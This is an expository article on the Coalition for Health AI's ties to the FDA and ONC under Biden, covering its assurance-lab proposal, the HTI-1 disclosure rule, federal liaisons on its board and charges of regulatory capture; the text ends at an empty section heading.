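# The Coalition for Health AI and its ties to the FDA and ONC under the Biden administration

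## CHAI, the FDA and ONC from 2021 to 2023

The Coalition for Health AI (CHAI) is a private American nonprofit that writes voluntary standards for artificial intelligence in health care. Its members include hospital systems, universities and technology companies. Under President Biden, it had close ties to two agencies within the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS): the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, and the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which certifies health record software. An FDA official and the head of ONC co-wrote CHAI's best-known proposal, a plan for independent laboratories to test health AI, and both were nonvoting members of its board for about four months in 2024. Trump administration officials later accused CHAI of trying to capture AI regulation, according to Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI's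 AI oversight ambitions falter with scrapped AI labs*. Regulatory capture means that a regulator serves the firms it regulates or lets them write the rules.

### Founders and federal observers

CHAI began with conversations among Brian Anderson, a physician at MITRE (a nonprofit that runs research centers for the federal government), John Halamka of Mayo Clinic and Michael Pencina of Duke University. In Healthcare Innovation's *MITRE's Brian Anderson, M.D., Explains Coalition's AI Blueprint* (2023), Anderson recalled that many people were asking the three of them for best practices. A quick survey had found more than 130 published standards but no consensus. The three wanted to settle on shared principles first, then write technical guides that a developer or a hospital committee could follow.

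Sources give different founding dates for CHAI. The Milken Institute's short biography *Brian Anderson* gives 2021, while CHAI's own early statements give a launch in spring 2022. Both dates can be right if CHAI started privately in 2021 and launched publicly in 2022. Applied Clinical Trials' *Increased Use of Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare Calls for Development of Assurance* gives December 2022, which is too late because CHAI had already held several workshops and posted a draft framework by then.

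In an autumn 2022 update, CHAI listed ten members: three technology companies (Microsoft, Google and Change Healthcare), MITRE, and six universities and health systems (Mayo Clinic, Stanford, Duke, Johns Hopkins, UC Berkeley and UC San Francisco). CHAI also named Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientist, among its cofounders. The Gordon and Betty Moore Foundation funded the first workshop, on bias, equity and fairness. Later workshops covered testing and safety, transparency, and the monitoring of models in use.

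The FDA and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) were CHAI's first "federal observers," and ONC became the third in autumn 2022. ONC's website carried a summary of Healthcare IT News' *Guidelines for use of AI in healthcare are on track, says CHAI* that named all three agencies. By April 2023, CHAI (2023) counted six observers, having added the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP). An undated slide deck from when CHAI claimed more than 800 private-sector organizations lists ten names under the heading "US Govt Partners," including the Department of Veterans Affairs and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention.

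CHAI used terms such as "partner" and "observer" loosely, although "partner" suggests a closer role. In its April 2023 release, it wrote both that experts had worked "under the observation of" federal agencies and that its approach was "in collaboration with" them. These descriptions are CHAI's own, and they show contact and interest but not that any agency approved what CHAI wrote.

### What each agency could regulate

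The FDA's authority depends on whether a piece of software counts as a medical device. If it does, the maker generally needs the agency's authorization before selling it, though the FDA exempts some low-risk products. In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress took some decision support software out of the device definition. The FDA explains the four conditions in FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), and software must meet all of them to escape:

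1. It does not analyze medical images, or signals and patterns such as a heart tracing.
2. It works from medical information of the ordinary kind, such as a lab result or a clinical guideline.
3. It gives recommendations to a health professional and does not replace that person's judgment.
4. It lets the professional review the basis for a recommendation independently, so that he or she need not rely primarily on the software.

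A program that measures a nodule on a CT scan fails the first condition and is a device. A model that predicts a cardiovascular event within the next 24 hours is also a device. The FDA reasons that a clinician making an urgent decision is unlikely to have time to check how the software reached its answer. Software that advises patients directly is a device too.

The 2022 version of this guidance applied for most of the time CHAI was drafting its standards. The FDA kept many of the same policies in 2026, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). FDA Law Blog's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (2026) identifies the treatment of software that offers a single answer as the biggest change. In 2022 the FDA treated a program as a device if it gave the clinician one specific output instead of a list of options. The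 agency now says it will not enforce device requirements where only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. The FDA therefore sought to regulate somewhat more clinical AI in 2022 and 2023 than it does today.

ONC runs a voluntary certification program for health record software and has no power to keep a model off the market. Vendors join the program largely because Medicare cuts payments to hospitals that don't use certified systems. In December 2023, ONC finalized the HTI-1 rule, which requires vendors of certified software to disclose information about the predictive models they supply with it. In *ONC Decision Support Interventions Certification Criteria*, AHIMA, an association of health information professionals, calls the rule HHS's first attempt to regulate AI tools beyond FDA-regulated devices.

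ONC cast its net wide. Its definition, in ONC's *Decision Support Interventions*, takes in technology that learns relationships from training data and then produces a prediction, classification, recommendation or similar output to support a decision. Vendors judge for themselves whether a product fits; ONC does not assess particular models. Nor did ONC exempt software that the FDA already regulates. As Mondaq's *ONC Final Rule on Health Data Technology and Interoperability Focuses on AI* explains, a model under the ONC rule may be an FDA device, may qualify for the exemption, or may lie outside the FDA's territory altogether. The two agencies' powers thus overlap without matching:

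| | Comes with certified record software | Bought or built separately |
|---|---|---|
| **FDA device** | Both agencies: a record vendor's model that predicts a cardiovascular event within 24 hours | FDA only: a standalone program that measures nodules on CT scans |
| **Not an FDA device** | ONC only: a record vendor's model that ranks treatment options and shows its basis for them | Neither: a hospital's own model for scheduling or billing |

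Even in the "ONC only" case, HTI-1 requires a vendor to tell a hospital about a model, but the government doesn't test whether the model works at that hospital. CHAI aimed to fill this gap with its proposals.

The two officials who mattered most in what followed were Troy Tazbaz, director of the FDA's Digital Health Center of Excellence, and Micky Tripathi, National Coordinator for Health Information Technology and head of ONC. CHAI (2024) gave those titles when it announced its board. Fierce Healthcare later wrongly described Tazbaz as head of the FDA's whole device center, a more senior post. CHAI billed FDA Commissioner Robert Califf as a keynote speaker at a webinar in March 2024, but he never sat on its board.

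### The Blueprint of April 2023

CHAI's first year of workshops led to its *Blueprint for Trustworthy AI Implementation Guidance and Assurance for Healthcare*, a 24-page document it released on April 4, 2023, after taking public comment on a draft. The problem it addresses was real. CHAI cited a review of 232 algorithms for diagnosing COVID-19 or predicting its course, all of which had a high or unclear risk of bias. Most of the document describes trustworthy health AI as useful, safe, transparent, explainable, fair, secure and protective of privacy. CHAI took this structure from the AI Risk Management Framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency.

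In the closing section, "Next Steps," CHAI proposed assurance labs to evaluate tools and processes submitted by hospitals and vendors. It also proposed a public registry of AI tools similar to ClinicalTrials.gov, secure environments for testing models on health data, and template contracts to shorten legal negotiations over that data. Each evaluation would produce a report in a standard format, possibly a model card, which is a short document describing a model's purpose, data, performance and limits. Advisory services would help small and rural hospitals that lack their own experts. CHAI required the labs to be independent and free of conflicts of interest, so that they would set minimum requirements without picking winners. It did not explain how a lab run by one of its own members would meet that requirement.

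CHAI did not settle what legal standing any of this would have. It suggested that "adjudicating bodies" might be needed and that passing a test might become certifiable, but it also warned against excessive regulatory requirements for health systems. Anderson was no more definite in the Healthcare Innovation interview, where he compared the labs both to the certification of clinical laboratories under CLIA, a federal legal requirement, and to the private underwriting labs that test electrical devices.

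The government's recorded role in CHAI's Blueprint is modest. CHAI thanked the six observer agencies in the acknowledgments, and the copyright lines name MITRE and Duke. An OSTP official, Alan Mislove, was scheduled to give the keynote at the launch webinar. The traceable influence on ideas at this stage runs mainly from government to CHAI. Besides the NIST framework, CHAI drew on OSTP's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, and Anderson said a passage there about evaluation by independent third parties inspired the labs.

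### The executive order of October 2023

On October 30, 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which gave agencies across the government instructions on AI. Its health section, 8(b), gave HHS 90 days to set up an AI task force, which then had a year to write a strategic plan for the responsible use of AI in health and human services, "possibly including regulatory action" (Federal Register, 2023). HHS also had a year to start a safety program that would track clinical errors caused by AI, and to develop a strategy for regulating AI in drug development.

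The instruction most relevant to CHAI gave HHS 180 days, until late April 2024, to develop a strategy for determining whether health AI maintains an appropriate level of quality. That work had to include an "AI assurance policy" for evaluating the performance of AI tools, and had to cover the infrastructure for assessing tools before they reach the market and overseeing them afterward against real-world data. Biden did not specify who should do the testing, and Section 8(b) does not mention CHAI or assurance labs. The section does give private bodies a role in other work. HHS was to run the safety program with Patient Safety Organizations, which collect reports of medical errors, and to consider public-private partnerships for drug regulation.

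CHAI had been writing about "assurance" for six months by then, but the shared vocabulary is weak evidence that the White House got the word from CHAI. CHAI's Blueprint cited an AI assurance guide from a British government body, so people who worked on AI policy were already using the term. President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025 (Congressional Research Service, *Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Health Care*, 2025), ten days after HHS published its strategic plan.

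### The proposal in JAMA

On December 20, 2023, seven weeks after Biden signed the order and one week after ONC released HTI-1, the medical journal JAMA published the fullest version of the lab idea online, with print publication the following month. *A Nationwide Network of Health AI Assurance Laboratories* (Shah, Halamka et al., 2024) called for a public-private partnership to support a network of labs across the country. CHAI counts five of the nine authors as cofounders: Anderson, Halamka, Pencina, Nigam Shah of Stanford and Suchi Saria of Johns Hopkins. Two were federal officials, Tazbaz and Tripathi, and the other two were Hailey Hildahl and Alison Callahan.

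They start by noting that there is plenty of guidance on evaluating AI, including more than 200 recommendations on how to report a model's performance or describe its data. But the many trials of individual models have used different criteria, which makes the models hard to compare. No public, nationwide mechanism lets anyone evaluate a health AI model objectively and keep checking it once clinicians are using it. Regulated AI has a framework for safety and effectiveness, the authors write, and models outside regulation deserve similar rigor. Applied Clinical Trials quotes their examples of uses for such models, which include billing, scheduling, public health surveillance and the early detection of disease. The last is a doubtful example, since the FDA counts some software that makes urgent predictions as a device.

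Halamka described the labs' work in more detail for Mayo Clinic's website. A lab would check a model's technical performance and potential for bias, and then how well it works for particular groups of patients. Prospective studies would show whether clinicians can use it. Before deployment, the lab would also simulate what happens when a hospital acts on the model's output, given the hospital's policies and available staff, because an accurate alert does little good if nobody is free to respond. Monitoring would continue after the model went into use.

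Results would go into a national registry open to the public. The authors also suggested that labs could work with developers to fix specific faults, such as bias. This would make the labs more useful but less clearly independent, because a lab might evaluate a model it had helped fix. They said the labs could also provide "services supporting federal regulation" and help put regulatory guidance into practice.

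Shah and colleagues considered other arrangements: labs at individual health systems, labs run by the national government, commercial labs, and support for developers to test their products locally. In *Is Your AI Algorithm Ready for Prime Time?*, Halamka and Cerrato argued that small hospitals would fall behind large academic centers if every provider had to build its own lab, and that commercial labs controlled by big AI developers would raise ethical problems. They also warned that a national network could approve algorithms that fail locally if it ignored how individual providers work. In their JAMA paper, Shah and colleagues proposed starting with a few labs that would try different approaches, in a network that could include both public and private organizations.

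The article is important evidence about CHAI's ties to government because of who wrote it, although it has no legal force and did not create the partnership it called for. Tazbaz and Tripathi held senior posts at two of the agencies that health AI developers had most reason to watch, and they co-wrote a plan for outside labs just as HHS was starting work on the assurance policy that Biden had ordered. CHAI's leaders then described the government's involvement in strong terms. Halamka and Cerrato listed the FDA and ONC, alongside Google and Microsoft, as stakeholders in a "national initiative" to establish the labs. In March 2024 CHAI called the article "its proposal." By then seven of the nine authors had positions at CHAI: Anderson as chief executive, Halamka, Pencina, Saria and Shah as directors, and the two federal officials as non-voting liaisons to the board.

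## The HTI-1 rule and CHAI's model card, 2023 to 2024

ONC proposed and finalized HTI-1 while it was a federal observer at CHAI, and ONC's head, Micky Tripathi, co-wrote the JAMA article during the same period. If CHAI shaped a binding federal rule in these years, HTI-1 is the most likely one. The draft and final requirements are public, as are many of the objections, so readers can compare the changes each group requested with those ONC made.

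### From the draft to the deadline

The proposed rule appeared in the Federal Register (2023) on April 18, 2023, two weeks after CHAI released its Blueprint. Most of it had nothing to do with AI. The AI part revised an older requirement that certified record software offer decision support, such as warnings about drug interactions, which ONC had imposed in 2010. In 2015, ONC also required the software to show four facts, which it called "source attributes," about where each piece of advice came from. The 2023 proposal included a much longer list for predictive models. Tripathi compared the result to a "standardized nutrition label for an algorithm," according to ExecutiveGov.

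The public had until June 20 to comment. Meanwhile, a task force of ONC's official advisory committee spent seven weeks on the draft. ONC's *HTI-1 Proposed Rule Task Force 2023 Meeting Transcript* (2023) lists employees of the record vendor Oracle Health and the hospital chain HCA Healthcare among the members. At the June 9 meeting, ONC said the recommendations would go to the full committee for a vote, then to Tripathi and into the public docket. The task force thus gave industry a formal way to advise ONC that did not involve CHAI.

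HHS (2023) announced the final HTI-1 rule on December 13, 2023. The published rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (ONC, 2024), describes its AI provisions as especially aligned with Biden's executive order, although ONC had proposed them six months before he signed it.

HTI-1 took effect on March 11, 2024, though some sources give the date as February 8. HHS (2024) mistakenly used the earlier date when it published the rule on January 9, and *HHS rule goes into effect after pushback from Epic, Amazon*, in Becker's Hospital Review, repeated it. By law, a major rule can't take effect until 60 days after it is published or Congress receives it, whichever is later. Congress received HTI-1 on January 10, so HHS corrected the date in the Federal Register (2024).

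Vendors cared more about December 31, 2024, the deadline for giving customers software that met the new AI requirements. After that, software without the new functions would no longer meet the federal definition of a basic health record system. Medicare's payment policy refers to that definition, according to ONC's *Decision Support Interventions (DSI) and Predictive Models* (2023), so few vendors could ignore the deadline. ONC's *HTI-1 Final Rule* states that certified software supports care at more than 96% of hospitals and 78% of office-based physicians.

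### What the rule required

ONC's case for the rule was partly economic. A developer knows far more about its model than a hospital does. If buyers can't tell a good model from a bad one, they won't pay extra for the good one, and its developer may leave the market. Voluntary standards had not solved this problem. ONC cited research showing that developers of commonly used models often did not follow existing reporting guidelines.

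ONC counts software as a "predictive decision support intervention" if it was trained on data, regardless of its level of risk. The definition covers sepsis models and language models that draft clinical notes. It excludes body mass index calculators and scores based on expert consensus, because neither was trained on data.

Under HTI-1, a record vendor must disclose information about its own models and any other company's models that it takes responsibility for in its product. The rule requires no disclosure for models that a hospital builds or buys separately, but the record software must give the hospital blank fields for entering the same information about them.

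In a guide for vendors, ONC (2024) lists 31 source attributes for predictive models, compared with 13 for decision support based on fixed rules. The 31 range from the developer's name to the model's accuracy at the hospital using it. ONC set no minimum score for any of them and did not say which measure of accuracy or fairness a vendor should use.

The attributes are there to help users judge whether a model is fair, appropriate, valid, effective and safe, a test that ONC abbreviates to FAVES. The proposed rule defines the terms as follows:

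- **Fair:** the model shows no bias or favoritism toward people because of their characteristics.
- **Appropriate:** it suits the setting and the patients.
- **Valid:** it estimates what it is supposed to estimate accurately, both in data from its original source and in data from elsewhere.
- **Effective:** it has brought a meaningful benefit in real-world conditions.
- **Safe:** it poses no unacceptable risks, and its probable benefits outweigh its probable risks.

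The list is demanding, but it does not set a legal standard that a model has to pass, so a vendor could disclose that its model performed badly and still comply.

Vendors also had to analyze each model they supplied for risks to eight qualities (validity, reliability, robustness, fairness, intelligibility, safety, security and privacy), reduce those risks, and set policies for acquiring, managing and using data. They had to post a summary of these practices on a public web page. ONC let vendors choose their own methods and decide how much detail to give.

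Enforcement was light. Vendors attested to a certification body that they met the requirement, and as of May 2024 ONC had no test procedure to check this. ONC's later proposed rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (HTI-5), would remove what the agency now calls the "model card" requirements.

### A sepsis model under HTI-1 and on CHAI's card

ONC names models that predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, as an example of what the rule covers. A health record vendor that supplies a hospital with a model scoring each inpatient's sepsis risk has the same duties under the rule whether or not the FDA also counts the model as a device.

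CHAI released a draft of its own model card in October 2024, ten months after the final rule and shortly before the vendors' deadline. It offered the card to hospitals choosing products and to health record vendors that had to comply with HTI-1. The table compares the card with the rule for the sepsis model and gives the number of source attributes in parentheses.

| | What HTI-1 makes the vendor disclose | What CHAI's card asks for |
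|---|---|---|
| **Identity** | Developer and contact details; who funded the work; what the score means; that it is a prediction (4) | Developer, contact and funding, plus version, release date and regulatory status |
| **Purpose** | Intended use, patients and users; whether the score informs or replaces a clinician's judgment (4) | The same, plus directions for use and how the model fits into daily work |
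| **Limits** | Uses to avoid, such as scoring children if the model learned from adults; known risks (2) | The same, plus known biases and a clinical risk level |
| **Training data** | Which patients were in or out; use of data such as race and sex; how representative the data are; how relevant they are to the hospital (4) | Type of model, sources of its inputs and a description of the development data |
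| **Fairness methods** | How the developer sought fair output and reduced bias (2) | How the developer reduced bias |
| **Outside testing** | Where the test took place, who ran it, on which patients and how (4, all of which may be "not available") | For each reported result, the type of test, the data and the validation process |
| **Results** | Accuracy and fairness in data from the original source (2); the same in outside data, and any studies of patient outcomes (3, which may be "not available") | Measures of usefulness, fairness and safety, each with a goal, a result and an interpretation |
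| **Upkeep** | How the developer monitors accuracy and fairness (2); results at this hospital and the schedule for updates and corrections (4, which may be "not available") | Plans for maintenance |
| **Other** | Nothing further among the attributes | Security practices, patient consent, reimbursement and the people the developer consulted |

HTI-1 and CHAI's model card cover much of the same information, so a vendor that had gathered it for one could reuse it for the other. Developers give more context about results on CHAI's card. Companies that HTI-1 doesn't cover, such as a startup selling a sepsis model directly to hospitals, can also use the card. Using it is voluntary, whereas a health record vendor that ignored HTI-1 risked losing its certification.

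HTI-1 is weakest in its requirements on testing and results. A vendor may mark 11 of the 31 attributes as unavailable, and nine of those concern what a hospital most needs to know: how the model performs outside the data it came from, or whether it helps patients. A 2021 study cited in ONC's own proposal shows why this information matters. Andrew Wong and colleagues tested a widely used sepsis model on patients from a health system that had not supplied data for its development, and found that the model performed relatively poorly.

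HTI-1 would not have required the vendor to run that test, but the software would have had to show that the information was missing. A vendor that learns of a later test has to add the results. The rule thus gives a hospital grounds to ask questions, but a vendor can avoid reporting poor results by not testing for them.

### Industry's objections and what changed

Large technology companies opposed the draft. Amazon Web Services argued that ONC should regulate only software that poses a meaningful risk to patients, not back-office programs that help hospitals run efficiently. It also feared that disclosure would expose trade secrets and that the rule would bring more software under FDA regulation, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Amazon, Google push back against ONC's predictive healthcare AI rules*. Google called the definitions vague and said that a developer using a language model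 for billing and record keeping couldn't tell whether the rule applied. It wanted exemptions for administrative tools and for consumer products such as fitness apps, and warned that developers might pass their costs on to customers. Becker's also lists Epic, the largest American health record vendor, as an opponent but doesn't give its reasons.

The EHR Association, the record vendors' trade group, had more practical complaints. In *The Undue Burden of ONC's HTI-1 On Providers, HIT Developers*, the association's chair, Bucciferro (2023), asked for a narrower definition, called the timetable unrealistic, and said vendors should not be responsible for alerts their customers had created. Some criticism came from people who were not protecting a company's products. Mandel, Gottlieb and Mandl (2023), who wrote in support of open standards for health data, thought it was too early to fix a list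 of attributes for models.

ONC narrowed record vendors' responsibility for other companies' models. The draft covered any predictive tool that a vendor's software "enables or interfaces with." Under that wording, the rule would have applied to an outside company's program even if the vendor's software only let clinicians open it through a single sign-on. The vendor could have marked missing information about the program as unavailable, but would still have had to manage its risks. The final rule covers only the tools the vendor supplies, even if another company's model sends its results straight into the patient's record. The change substantially benefited record vendors. It also helped outside developers, whose models fall outside the rule unless a record vendor takes responsibility for them.

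ONC also addressed concerns about trade secrets. The draft rule would have let ONC demand detailed risk management documents from vendors. The final requirements, as ONC describes them in its guide, do not include that power, and the public summary does not have to reveal code or how the developer tuned the model.

The companies lost on other points. The definition still covers low-risk and administrative tools when they are part of certified record software, including the kind of note-drafting programs Amazon had called lower risk. ONC also kept the deadline for decision support, though it extended some other dates in the rule, as Fox reported in *ONC inks final health IT certification rule*. Electronic Health Reporter's *Concerns and Uncertainty in the Wake of Sweeping HTI-1 Rule* shows that the EHR Association was still complaining about this part of the rule in early 2024.

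### How much of this came from CHAI?

CHAI had opportunities to influence ONC, which was already an observer while CHAI drafted the Blueprint. ONC wrote in the Federal Register that it had learned about current practice through "conversations with interested parties," without naming them. In a footnote on industry efforts, it cited a 2022 article by three CHAI cofounders, Halamka, Saria and Shah. It also cited there work by law professors, a medical informatics association and the Health AI Partnership, another collaboration on health AI. ONC did not name CHAI in the footnote or elsewhere in its explanation of why the rule was needed.

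The main ideas in HTI-1 come from sources older than CHAI. ONC was requiring source attributes six years before CHAI existed, and it cited papers from 2019 and 2020 for model cards and nutrition labels. The Blueprint came out only two weeks before the proposal, too late for its final version to have had much effect on a long and technical draft. Its list of qualities also differs from ONC's. For example, it has separate headings for explainability and privacy, and it does not use the five-part FAVES test.

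Some of the borrowing seems to have gone the other way, from ONC to the JAMA article. The article used the FAVES test eight months after ONC published it. Its four examples of uses for health AI, including billing and scheduling, were ones ONC had given in April. This is not surprising, since Tripathi was an author of the article.

HTI-1 doesn't include CHAI's most distinctive proposal, assurance labs. It neither creates them nor requires anyone to use one. The rule includes a question about who tested a model on outside data, but "not available" is an acceptable answer. ONC also justified the rule by pointing out that developers were ignoring voluntary guidelines, which is awkward for CHAI because it writes such guidelines.

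A comment letter from CHAI asking for particular changes would be stronger evidence of influence. Becker's Hospital Review reported on comments from Amazon and Google but mentioned none from CHAI. CHAI could still have sent a letter or spoken privately with ONC, but the changes ONC made can all be explained without it. The EHR Association had publicly asked for the biggest change.

The case that HTI-1 influenced CHAI is much stronger. CHAI's card came after the rule, covers most of the same topics and was partly meant to help vendors comply. In its May 2024 guide, ONC wrote that the source attributes would give "public-private collaboratives" a baseline for their own model cards. It also encouraged industry and professional groups to work out which information suited each use. This gave CHAI a chance to influence how vendors complied with the rule, because hospitals might come to expect the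 measures on its card. But ONC did not require the card or give it any special status. The guide's recommended resources for managing risk included NIST's framework and several others but nothing from CHAI, even though Tripathi was then a nonvoting member of CHAI's board.

The companies' opposition makes it hard to argue that they wrote HTI-1 through CHAI. Google, a CHAI member, objected to the draft's basic definition, which ONC kept broad. Amazon and Epic were not among the ten members CHAI listed in 2022, so their objections are weaker evidence about CHAI. A company that opposes a draft can still shape the final version. Record vendors did get a less burdensome rule, but they got it after asking publicly through their own trade association.

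## Federal officials on CHAI's board, March to July 2024

Micky Tripathi, the head of ONC, joined CHAI's board less than three months after ONC finalized HTI-1. CHAI (2024) announced the board on March 4, 2024, when it relaunched as a nonprofit. Tripathi and the FDA's Troy Tazbaz served as nonvoting "federal liaisons" alongside seven voting directors.

| Board member | Employer | Other roles |
|---|---|---|
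| John Halamka, chair | Mayo Clinic Platform | CHAI cofounder |
| Michael Pencina, secretary and treasurer | Duke University and Duke Health | CHAI cofounder |
| Suchi Saria | Johns Hopkins University | CHAI cofounder; founder and president of Bayesian Health, an AI company |
| Nigam Shah | Stanford University and Stanford Health Care | CHAI cofounder |
| Eric Horvitz | Microsoft | CHAI cofounder; co-chair of its industry advisory board |
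| Morgan Cheatham | Bessemer Venture Partners, an investment firm | Chair of CHAI's start-up advisory board |
| Jennifer Goldsack | Digital Medicine Society, a nonprofit | Co-chair of CHAI's patient advisory board |
| Troy Tazbaz (no vote) | FDA | Co-chair of CHAI's government advisory board |
| Micky Tripathi (no vote) | ONC | Co-chair of CHAI's government advisory board |

The government advisory board brought in six more federal officials, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Coalition for Health AI Names CEO, Directors, Advisory Boards*. They came from the Veterans Health Administration, the Medicare agency, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a federal health research agency, HHS's civil rights office and the White House science office. CHAI's announcement, as it appeared on its website in July 2024, lists four other advisory boards but not this one, and it is unclear why.

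### What a seat without a vote allows

Federal policy favors this kind of participation. The National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act requires agencies to consult private standards bodies and join their work when that serves the public interest. The White House's *Revised Circular A-119* of 2016 applies the law across the government. An official who represents an agency needs specific authorization, but can then debate, record opinions and chair a committee on equal terms with other members. Officials may also vote unless the law or their agency forbids it, so Tazbaz and Tripathi had a smaller formal role than the circular permits.

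The circular also cautions that an agency does not endorse a body's decisions by taking part in them, and that its representatives should avoid even the appearance of undue influence. The wording on undue influence is broad enough to cover both the agency's influence on the body and the body's influence on the agency.

Conflict-of-interest law is the other constraint. A criminal statute, 18 U.S.C. § 208, generally bars federal employees from working on a government matter that affects the finances of an organization they serve as a director. The Justice Department concluded in 1998 that employees may still sit on the boards of organizations doing the standard-setting work that Congress wanted agencies to join. A separate exemption, 5 CFR 2640.203(m), covers employees who serve on a nonprofit's board as part of their official duties. The Office of Government Ethics' *18 U.S.C. § 208(b)(2)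 Exemption for Official Participation in Nonprofit Organizations* (2013) explains that exemption's history and scope. A liaison without a vote might not count as a director. But these provisions deal with the nonprofit's own finances, so they don't resolve the concern CHAI's critics raised about its members' businesses.

The FDA has a more detailed rule for its own employees, 21 CFR 10.95, which applied to Tazbaz but not to Tripathi. Under the text in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), official participation in a private group's standard-setting works as follows:

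1. The group asks the FDA in writing, describes the activity and shows that it meets certain minimum standards.
2. The commissioner or a center director replies with a letter that states whether the employee will vote. The letter also states that the FDA does not endorse the group's decisions, and that the employee may not later sign the agency's ruling on the standard in question.
3. The FDA places the request and the reply in a public file.

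The commissioner can waive the second and third statements in that letter, but only in writing and for a stated public interest.

CHAI's plans seemed to fit poorly with the minimum standards. The activity must rest on sound science, must not be designed for any company's economic benefit, and must let outsiders give their views without paying a fee. It also may not involve "certification or specific approval of individual products or services." The FDA's staff manual, *Development and Use of Standards* (2007), still quoted these conditions in its 2025 version.

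CHAI's labs would have tested individual products and perhaps certified those that passed. If the labs had started approving products while Tazbaz was on the board, his seat would have been hard to reconcile with the FDA's own rule. But CHAI opened no labs during that time, and a lab that only publishes results arguably certifies nothing. The rule also does not apply to an employee who belongs to an organization but stays out of its standard-setting.

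Pencina told Fierce Healthcare that both men had obtained the appropriate federal sign-offs, but he did not say who had given them or on what conditions. If the FDA handled Tazbaz's seat under 21 CFR 10.95, the letters in its public file would show who approved it and on what conditions.

The two officials could not decide CHAI's policy, but they could hear its plans early and comment on them. Under the staff manual, an FDA liaison such as Tazbaz represents the agency, may not express personal views and must keep managers informed of significant developments. CHAI could therefore reasonably take what Tazbaz told the board as a guide to FDA thinking, even though it didn't bind the agency.

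### Califf's speech at the launch

The day after CHAI announced its board, FDA Commissioner Robert Califf spoke at its launch webinar. In his prepared text, *Remarks by FDA Commissioner Robert M. Califf* (Califf, 2024), he was warm toward CHAI but noncommittal about its main proposal, a network of assurance labs, which the FDA was considering along with an audit framework. He said that the FDA was working with public and private partners on a framework for assessing health AI because "this issue is too large to be contained within the FDA." The agency had already received more than 700 submissions for devices with AI and more than 300 for drugs and biological products with an AI component. He noted that many experts wanted a flexible certification process that would follow a product from before its release into everyday use.

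Press accounts made the speech sound more like a handover of AI oversight to the private sector. Fierce Healthcare reported Califf as saying that the FDA lacked the resources to create a framework for AI oversight and would look to CHAI for an approach to regulating generative AI. Reader (2024) reported in Politico that Califf believed the agency had too few staff to police the technology and saw a system led by the private sector as a way around the shortage.

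The prepared text doesn't mention a shortage of staff or money, though Califf may have added the point when he spoke. On generative AI, he wrote that the FDA looked forward to working with "communities like CHAI to inform the Agency's thinking." This invited CHAI to give advice, which is much less than asking it to design the rules, but a public invitation from the commissioner was still valuable to a young organization.

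Califf also criticized health systems in terms that applied to much of his audience. He was hearing that they judged AI tools by their effect on the bottom line, and he worried that hospitals would use algorithms to increase revenue rather than to improve patients' health. He said no American health system could systematically monitor a model's effects on patients after they left the hospital. Yet large health systems employed a majority of CHAI's voting directors, and Halamka expected major universities, many of which have their own hospitals, to host the labs.

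### The charge of regulatory capture

Startups and their investors objected first. Julie Yoo, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, told Reader that several organizations in line to review AI products ran AI incubators. The companies in those incubators could compete with the companies under review. Punit Soni, whose company Suki AI sells software that reduces doctors' paperwork, warned of regulatory capture by large technology companies.

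Both had money at stake, since a16z invests in startups and Soni runs one. Yoo's point still holds, because a university that tests a rival's model has a reason to judge it harshly, or at least slowly, and may learn how the model works. Fierce Healthcare later described intellectual property as a particular difficulty for labs at academic medical centers.

Anderson replied that small companies that wanted a say should join. He said about 1,800 organizations had signed up, including more than 600 health systems. Small rural hospitals could become labs too, and Halamka promised dues on a sliding scale. These replies did not address what would happen when a lab tested a competitor's product.

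Shamim Nemati, a medical researcher at the University of California San Diego, had a different complaint. He wanted AI to go through government-regulated clinical trials at several sites. Anderson answered that labs would be cheaper because they would test models on past patient data. That is true, but tests on past data can't show whether a tool changes what clinicians do.

The argument reached Congress on May 22, at a hearing of the House Energy and Commerce health subcommittee. CHAI was a small part of the hearing, which covered drugs, biologics and devices. The House Energy and Commerce Committee Democrats' *Check Up* (2024) lists three FDA center directors as witnesses. Representative Mariannette Miller-Meeks, a Republican and a physician, asked whether the FDA would outsource certification to CHAI. Fox's *House Health Subcommittee grills FDA leaders over med device missteps* reports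 that she said CHAI's membership was not diverse enough. She said that Google and Microsoft were founding members and that Mayo Clinic, which employed some of CHAI's leaders, had more than 200 AI deployments. She also said the arrangement did not "pass the smell test" and showed "clear signs of attempt at regulatory capture."

Jeff Shuren, who ran the FDA's device center, answered that his staff served as federal liaisons to CHAI, as they did to other AI coalitions, and did not use it to review applications. He had told CHAI that it needed more members from the medical device industry. He said his office might consider CHAI's work, but "they don't work for us, and we don't work for them."

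Shuren answered directly about product reviews, but his other testimony shows why Miller-Meeks had reason to ask. He told the subcommittee that the number of AI products would "skyrocket" and that the FDA would never have the resources to review them all. Generative AI did not suit a regulatory framework built around hardware. He saw third-party certification as the solution, and CHAI was the most prominent group offering to organize third-party testing.

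Shuren also said that such a system "would require help from Congress." By the FDA's account, then, it needed new legislation, which would have had to pass a House controlled by Republicans, CHAI's main critics in Congress. This is strong evidence that the FDA was not about to hand CHAI its authority over devices. For software outside the FDA's authority, though, hospitals could choose to rely on a private lab without any change in the law.

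Republican lawmakers followed with a letter to the FDA on June 18, asking what role the agency had in CHAI's labs and how the labs' work would differ from the FDA's authority to approve devices. *Lawmakers blast FDA for relationship to AI advocacy group* (Aguilar, 2024) reports that they argued the partnership would build a "clear conflict of interest" into the way AI standards are set, pointing to Microsoft, Google and the health systems that incubate AI businesses. Fierce Healthcare quotes a milder passage, in which the lawmakers supported the FDA's objectives but warned against "outsourcing FDA equities," meaning the agency's responsibilities. They also objected that groups like CHAI did not guarantee small businesses a place in their governance.

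Pencina called that last statement false. He told Fierce Healthcare that CHAI had hundreds of startup members and no interest in pushing a particular regulation. The board included Cheatham, who invested in young companies, and Saria, who had founded one. But the lawmakers had written that CHAI did not *ensure* small companies a place, and having two directors with ties to startups does not guarantee one.

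### One vote in seven

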